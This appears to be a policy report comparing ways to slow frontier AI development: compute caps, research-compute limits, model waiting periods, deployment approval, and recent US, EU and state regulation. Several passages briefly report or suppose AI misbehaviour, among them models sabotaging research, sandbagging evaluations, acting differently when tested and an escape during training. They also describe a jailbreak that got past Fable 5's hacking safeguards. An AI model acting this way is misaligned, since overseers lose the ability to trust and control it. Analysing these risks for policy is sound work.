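Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate measures. GPT-2's text prediction is a narrow test that misses most of the benefit of post-training. Benchmark scores capture that benefit, but they can overstate efficiency when a developer distills a stronger model, because the count usually leaves out the stronger model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute.

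After a late start, the stronger models already exist and can serve as teachers for distillation, so the faster estimates are a reasonable guide to how soon a developer under the cap could match the models now on sale. Those estimates may overstate how quickly the developer could surpass these models, since distillation alone doesn't produce a student better than its teacher.

There is also evidence that a cap would erode more slowly than the headline rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a better balance between model size and data, and to the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, modern methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The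 apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore partly be a few old ones that become more useful as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown, and a cap would stop that growth.

That argument is plausible for network designs but weaker for data. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose over the year to early 2026 with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Planning a cap around the slowest estimates would be risky.

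Unlike MIRI's cap, a cap at the size of today's largest runs would let companies keep advancing the frontier from the first day. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without the cap and threefold with it. Assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the cap would slow progress to log 3 / log 15, or about 41% of full speed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the figure is 59%. With the threshold 12 months away and a lead time of 3 months, the cap would gain about 13 months in the first case and 6 in the second. It would gain less if companies were now increasing their training compute more slowly.

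Automated AI research could shorten all of these times, because a cap on training doesn't prevent companies from using existing models to do research. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency work, a yearly tripling of efficiency would become a ninefold gain, and the tenfold increase would take about 13 months instead of 25.

Whether that acceleration would sustain itself is uncertain. Tadepalli modeled AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more kinds of research tasks fast enough, and the amount of research each unit of compute can do has to grow fast enough. Recent data suggest that AI is taking over tasks fast enough but that efficiency growth is borderline. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the feedback needs a factor of 2. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations,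 but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more skeptical that AI progress is already accelerating in a self-sustaining way. They estimate that a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, while a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%, though they think the 9% figure has been rising. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, so a strict cap could weaken the feedback in ways the 49% doesn't reflect.

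### Post-training and longer inference

A developer can also make a model more capable without a larger initial run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. A cap based only on the initial run would have treated GPT-5 as less advanced than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. It also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about a factor of 10 on science and mathematics tests.

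Regulators can close much of this gap by counting all the computation used to train a model. The EU includes post-training and the generation of artificial training data in a model's total, and MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts the weights. But the limits are hard to set. Ord estimates that the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 model took about 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit for existing models, and doubts that it improved performance much. A more efficient technique might achieve more within the limit. Regulators would also have to add successive runs together, because otherwise a company could divide one large run into many small ones.

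A training cap doesn't limit inference, however broadly a regulator counts training compute. A reasoning model usually does better on a hard problem when it can work for longer, trying several approaches and checking its answers. Ord reports that using ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more initial training. By this estimate, a model trained on 10²⁴ operations might match one trained on 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference.

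Using more compute at inference can only partly make up for a cap on training. The benefit often levels off after a few orders of magnitude, and it is largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. If every answer takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Someone with a few important tasks, such as designing a weapon or a better training method, might still accept that tradeoff. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements make inference about three times more efficient each year, so the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

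Companies can make the temporary benefit of longer inference permanent by training a model to produce the improved results directly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move and so played better than its network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the stronger moves without the search, and repeated the cycle. Within three days, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord was unsure whether language models could improve as much this way. If they can, a cap that leaves out the inference used to create training data would miss most of the compute involved.

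### How much compute new algorithms need

Better training methods weaken a cap over time, but the cap could slow their discovery if researchers needed large runs to find them. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each one.

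Most of the 36 innovations needed little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer used a machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these took many chips to test. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s per researcher, would still have allowed about half of the 36.

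These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers also say that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones, so finding a useful method takes more compute than the published experiments suggest. But researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully and look for different ideas. Under a cap, a new method would also only have to work in runs below the limit, where researchers could test it at full size.

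The compute used for such discoveries has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation that needs significant compute would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level would start to obstruct research as well as training. A limit on the total compute that companies allocate to research could have an effect sooner than a cap on individual runs.

### Banning research into better algorithms

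Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would look for violations by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so a secretly developed technique would be hard to use at scale in a monitored data center.

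Scher and colleagues argue that a cap can't last unless research is restricted too, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If efficiency triples every year, inspectors must watch clusters a third as large each year to catch the same capability, and a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers worse than restricting a small field. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

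One objection is that such a ban would suppress speech and useful science. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. A ban on AI algorithms would affect a much larger and more open field, and the line between a better medical model and a better general one would often be unclear.

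Critics also worry that tracking researchers and centralizing chips would help authoritarian governments. MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous in this respect, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave a handful of people with unrivaled power. That reply is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is fairly close. It also doesn't remove the danger of abuse, which MIRI proposes to address by keeping the powers narrow and having several countries control them.

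Enforcement is a more practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track a group that size. They would have more trouble with a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, with researchers who move to a country outside the agreement, or with a state's own classified program.

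Even a partly effective ban could be useful. If it halved the pace of efficiency progress, a tenfold increase under the cap would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Automated research is the biggest threat to such a ban. Interviews and employment records can reveal what human researchers are doing, but an AI agent can look for better algorithms on chips that appear to be serving customers. Barnett notes that a frontier model can run on only a few chips. MIRI's draft permits inference on existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. OpenAI now says it has an automated research intern. A government that adopted the draft today would have to decide whether to restrict what existing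 models may work on, and inspectors would find compliance with that restriction much harder to check than the size of a training run.

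## Limits on computing power used for AI research

An allocation limit restricts the share of its total compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. Unlike a training cap, it covers small experiments and AI research agents. It therefore directly limits the process that many people fear most near the threshold, in which a company uses its own models and chips to build better models.

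AI research can continue without a large training run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that putting off one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true delay is probably a little longer.

Compute for experiments may also explain more of the recent acceleration than METR thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress depends on research labor, human or AI, and on the compute available to test ideas:

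software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles the pace. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half after accounting for the extra compute that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers who become more productive. If so, Anthropic's research without AI would keep more than three quarters of its current pace, compared with 60% on METR's figure. A rule limiting only the use of AI agents would then slow research less than METR's figure implies, and a limit on research compute would look better by comparison.

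### Logging, classifying and capping compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, offers the most detailed design. Companies would first publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which show how much of their chips' time goes to each kind of work. A cap would then limit the share used for capabilities work.

Each company would keep a database of every workload and the chip-hours it used. For a research job, the entry would identify the owner, the code, the datasets and any AI agents that helped start it. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the exchange. Staff would convert usage on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. They would then use AI classifiers to help separate capabilities work from everything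 else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI for those purposes.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
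| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The small customer share in the first column is plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

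A company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the compute they use. An independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where false statements bring real liability. They accept that executives could still lie, or that employees could hide work from executives, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them.

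### How much delay a 15% cap would gain

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to set up a more durable policy. To start the cap in January, a government would have only about six weeks after the proposal's publication to adopt the rule.

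The project simulates policies like this with its AI Futures Model. In that model, progress comes from training compute and better software, which comes from experiments and research labor. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. A company that loses research compute still has its existing AI models and can keep improving them, so progress slows by less than the cut in compute. A modified version of the model projects that a tenfold cut would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

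Gan uses a simpler model, which makes it possible to check the estimate by hand:

pace of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share used for capabilities research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when aided by a model of capability F. Progress scales with the square root of x, so halving the share slows progress by about 29%. In Gan's main scenario, total compute doubles every six months.

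In the example above, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, counting the customer data used for training. Cutting that to 15% reduces the pace to 48% of what it would have been with the same models and chips. If total compute stayed constant, this would delay a threshold 12 months away by 13 months. But the company's stock of chips is growing, and after a year, 15% of its compute is four times what 15% was at the start. The table shows how this growth affects the delay.

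| Limit on capabilities research, starting at once | Delay if the threshold is 12 months away | Delay if it is 18 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of a growing total | 8 months | 9 months |
| 10% of a growing total | 10 months | 12 months |
| A fixed amount, equal to 15% of the starting total | 24 months | 48 months |

*Illustration: Gan's equation with total compute doubling every six months and capabilities research starting at 66%.*

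The figure in the first row is somewhat below the year that Larsen and Dean estimate, as expected, because the AI Futures Model is more sensitive to compute. Theirs is therefore a reasonable rough estimate. But both models depend on guesses about how much experiments matter, and no one has observed a frontier company working under such a limit on compute.

Limiting AI research compute to a fixed amount gains far more time than limiting it to a fixed share, a distinction that could easily get lost in drafting a law. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed-amount limit as a stopgap, holding compute spending on AI research to zero or to 10% of spending at the end of 2026. The drawback is that a company would have to find another use for nearly all its new chips.

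### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a similar limit, set through minimums for other uses of compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The stopgap of using all compute for customers is the same rule with the customer minimum set at 100%.

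A minimum for safety research would tempt companies to label capabilities work as safety work. This would be hard for outside regulators to detect, because they know less than the researchers do and much research is a mixture of the two. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would then pay for all the compute and give the results to its competitors. An auditor could mainly check whether the company had published the work, without deciding what kind of work it was.

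However, publication could make the safety research less useful. Safety researchers get more relevant results when they work on a company's real production models and code, which the company doesn't want to reveal. Companies would therefore publish results and code by default, with approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The project would start with a minimum of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities. The minimum could rise to 25% if the arrangement produced safety research without too much capabilities progress.

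In its simulations, the project assumed that the published safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the August version is roughly equivalent to the 10% limit in the table. Publication also helps companies outside the rule, including Chinese ones, which is one reason the project would not require American companies alone to publish all their AI research.

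Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the main scenario, a company at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule that also slows capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. This counts against limiting the compute used for capabilities research, but the result changes when research already takes a large share. On accounts where 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, taking compute from capabilities research becomes the smaller sacrifice. The probabilities of catastrophe come from an AI Futures Project example, so Gan's results are better evidence about where to take compute from than about how much doing so would reduce the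 risk.

### Doing AI research only with older models

Under another rule in the August proposal, a company could use an AI model in its research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule doesn't depend on shares of compute.

The rule has a larger effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind. If time horizons double every seven months, the older model has about 41% of the newest model's horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, the figure is about 18%. At that rate, a company whose newest model has a 27-hour horizon would have to do its research with a model whose horizon is about 5 hours. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate much have less reason to object to the rule, since on their view it would change little.

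According to the AI Futures Project, the rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, giving society some time to react. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide when a model is assisting with AI research. Fixing a bug in a text-filtering program may count, depending on how the text will be used. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but they would give companies more ways around the rule.

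Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future frontier models. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

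Lifland projects that the longer waiting period, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) calculate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence because both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling.

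The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model 60 days behind the newest has 68% of its time horizon, and one 14 days behind has 91%. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the critical level. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one. Westover would require a six-month lag, or bar companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. The second rule would get stricter every month as the permitted models fell further behind the frontier.

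In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two forecasters at the project, who post as elifland and romeo, judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags, which restrict newer models, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while deployment lags bring more of their benefit later.

### Mixed research, customer data and the last stages

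An allocation limit gives a company a strong reason to describe its research as falling outside the cap. Some research is also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside the cap has large benefits for capabilities. The rule is sensible for enforcement, but it means that some valuable safety research must share the 15% with other capabilities research.

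They also admit that their basic disclosure method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Staff under pressure could classify more and more projects favorably without anyone deciding to lie. They think further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. By Gan's equation, it would progress about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

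Companies could also get around the rule by training on customer data. The August proposal would ban this, while the November version permits it but counts the compute that produced the data toward the capabilities share. The November version is more flexible, but it requires auditors to trace where the data went. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so auditors would have no transcripts to read. A company could also have research done on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen would make each company state in its disclosures that it isn't doing this, which would make executives easier to punish if it was.

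Limiting AI research to a constant share of computing power also adds most of the extra time early in the process, when it is worth less than it would be later. For example, an early step in capability might take ten months at full speed, and a later step of the same size might take one month because better models are doing the research. Halving the pace would add ten months to the early step but only one to the later step. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness.

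The project replies that regulators should measure capabilities and tighten the shares as models improve. They would have to test unreleased models too, and companies might train those models to underperform. The project thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The older-models rule also helps because it allows faster progress than the August minimums early on and slower progress later.

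One argument for accepting some badly timed delay is that a government that waits for the dangerous stage may recognize it too late or change its mind. In August, members of the project disagreed about whether to slow AI sharply right away, but all favored a moderate trial to gain experience. By December, Lifland was recommending pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying to reach an international agreement. Westover is not sure that companies' weak security justifies a pause now, but thinks it should count in any decision about the pace, because thieves could steal the recipe for a dangerous model even if the company never used the model.

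Slowing research also carries a risk. In Gan's model, part of the danger grows with the number of months society spends with a given level of AI, because people can misuse an AI system every month it is available. More time for safety research reduces that danger, but only if companies use the time well.

### Taxes and data center moratoria

The blogger felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on compute below that cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The hard cap is meant for risks that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually. Regulators could adjust both, because no one knows exactly when the critical period will come.

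A tax on research lets each company keep its most valuable experiments and give up the rest, which is an advantage over a cap. But a tax also makes the resulting pace of research harder to predict. A company that believes it is close to automating AI research may be willing to pay almost any tax, so a cap is safer near that threshold.

Felipecalerof proposes taxing customers' use of the most capable AI models for a different purpose, to slow job losses. Without a limit on research, such a tax could backfire by making it less profitable to serve customers, which would give companies a reason to move chips to research. However, lower revenue would eventually leave them with less money for new chips.

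A moratorium on new data centers would slow the growth of total compute without changing how companies divide it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. But the model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, which is the main worry near the threshold. A moratorium would also take effect slowly, because companies would keep the chips they have already installed and could give research a larger share of them.

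Even so, governments may choose a moratorium first, because opposition to data centers is already strong. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) call this opposition a crucial element in the Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections. They expect construction to slow, and think developers will then concentrate more on useful applications. IFP opposes a ban on new data centers because it would slow AI research and also deny society compute for other problems, including safety.

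### Limits that apply only after a risk threshold

IFP would prepare for a slowdown now but begin one only if a defined danger appears. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, researching safety or building defenses against misuse. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

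Several of IFP's criteria for choosing policies address familiar objections. The measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile even if automated research is less dangerous than people fear. They should also avoid disadvantaging cautious companies or creating powers that a government is likely to abuse. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could allow a compromise, since people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development would expect the limits never to apply.

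A threshold that is early enough is hard to choose. The rule achieves nothing if a dangerous capability arrives by the time compute has been moved away from research. Westover makes a similar argument against halting only dangerous models, comparing it to driving toward a cliff and braking only at the edge.

IFP could answer that preparation shortens the delay, and many of its recommendations concern transparency and verification tools. The shorter delay is also the best argument for disclosures before any cap exists. Companies that already log and classify their compute could start obeying a limit much sooner than companies that must build that system after the threshold is passed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if no one works out a practical mechanism now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later.

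## Approval before internal use and public release

A deployment gate requires approval before an existing model can be used or released, whereas limits on research compute slow the development of the next model. A government or company can require this approval before staff use the model in their work, before customers can use it, or before anyone can download its weights.

### What each gate can stop

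Near the threshold, the main reason to review a model before internal use is to keep a misaligned model from sabotaging AI research. The review also slows the feedback loop, though a two-month review would slow it only modestly, about as much as the 60-day waiting period Amodei suggested.

A review before public release mainly guards against misuse. It gives the developer time to build safeguards and software companies time to fix flaws the model could exploit. It also keeps rivals from distilling the model. If the reviewers miss something, the developer can still switch the model off, because customers reach it only through the developer's servers.

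Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. Before publication, reviewers therefore have to judge whether the model would be acceptable without any safeguards.

Requiring approval only for public release does not restrict automated AI research inside the company. The company can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready, and can run more copies of it on chips that would otherwise have served customers. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that has to wait six months before each release will have internal models with time horizons about three times as long as those of any model the public can use. With a one-year wait, they will be about ten times as long.

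### OpenAI's reviews of its own models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next. During research, the model stays in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The company tests the model's alignment before staff can use it, then monitors its behavior closely. Before public release, the company adds protections against misuse and against misalignment in a model that huge numbers of people use at once.

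Requiring approval before internal use would not have prevented either of OpenAI's best-known accidents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and the model that escaped in September was still in training. This is a good reason for OpenAI's newer view that a training run needs safety documentation to continue.

Competition also puts pressure on the limits a company sets for itself. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had revised its framework and would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without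 a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released Astra despite the rating.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national requirements, which would bind its rivals too. These would include independent assessment and evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI has also proposed a series of capability thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a company would pass.

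### The US order on Claude Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to an administration official, the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

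At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers that night.

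The order lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let Commerce tell a single company that it needs a license when its products might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

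Both grounds were doubtful. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export, because the customer receives answers but not the weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

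Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible argument that access is an export because foreign users could obtain the technology by distilling the model from its answers. But the export rules already exempt a similar case. They do not treat showing the machine-readable version of a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from that version to the source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

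The order also skipped most of the usual checks. Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already asked in a congressional letter whether Commerce had followed the notice process for controlling an emerging technology.

The order showed that models can be shut off quickly, since Anthropic disabled two within hours. Its safety benefit is less clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company did train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Axios'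 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order also deprived allied countries of a tool for defending their networks.

The order did little to slow AI development. Anthropic could keep training new models, and its American staff could keep using Mythos 5 for research. A government that wanted to slow research would have had to restrict that internal use, and export law is poorly suited to that because it governs access by foreigners.

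The US government's regular system for reviewing models is voluntary. An executive order of June 2 set up government testing before release and, according to Axios, deliberately avoided licensing. Informal pressure can still restrict a release. According to Mayer Brown, on June 26 another developer gave its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, one-off private orders may be the only option Commerce has. Anthropic objected to the directive but supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

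### What European and state laws can delay

The European Union has the clearest legal power to keep a model off the market. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission would usually be acting against a model already on sale. A restriction would apply only in Europe, and the developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for research.

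The Commission's authority over that research is disputed. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law does not cover such testing.

The text of the act supports both sides. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But its preamble suggests that a model a company uses purely for internal processes may not count as being on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Those cases could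 settle whether Europe requires companies to meet conditions before using a model internally or only before selling it.

California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Unusually, the law also covers internal use. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff are using.

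SB 53 does not let any official block or delay a model, but it could still help indirectly. A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it promises in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready and then releases it anyway. But the company can also rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly build on such frameworks, so any vagueness or gaps in the frameworks carry over into the laws.

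New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the state's only means of stopping a model's release.

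### Safety cases

Approval requires a standard, and the simplest is a list of tests, such as one for whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A safety case requires more work from the developer, who has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. The main claim might be that using a model for AI research over the next three months will not cause a catastrophe. Reviewers then look for gaps, and the developer can't use or release the model until it has filled them.

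The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Until recently, developers relied mainly on the first argument. After a late start, they can no longer make it for the most capable models, at least in hacking, where OpenAI itself has rated Astra as Critical. The case then depends on containment and alignment, for which the evidence is weaker.

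OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the limits of that evidence. The company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behavior. One limit is that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test, which makes the result weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI doubts that its safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers have decades of records about how a part fails, but reviewers of a new frontier model can draw only on experience with its predecessors, which were less capable and may have failed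 in different ways.

### A maximum risk level set by outside assessors

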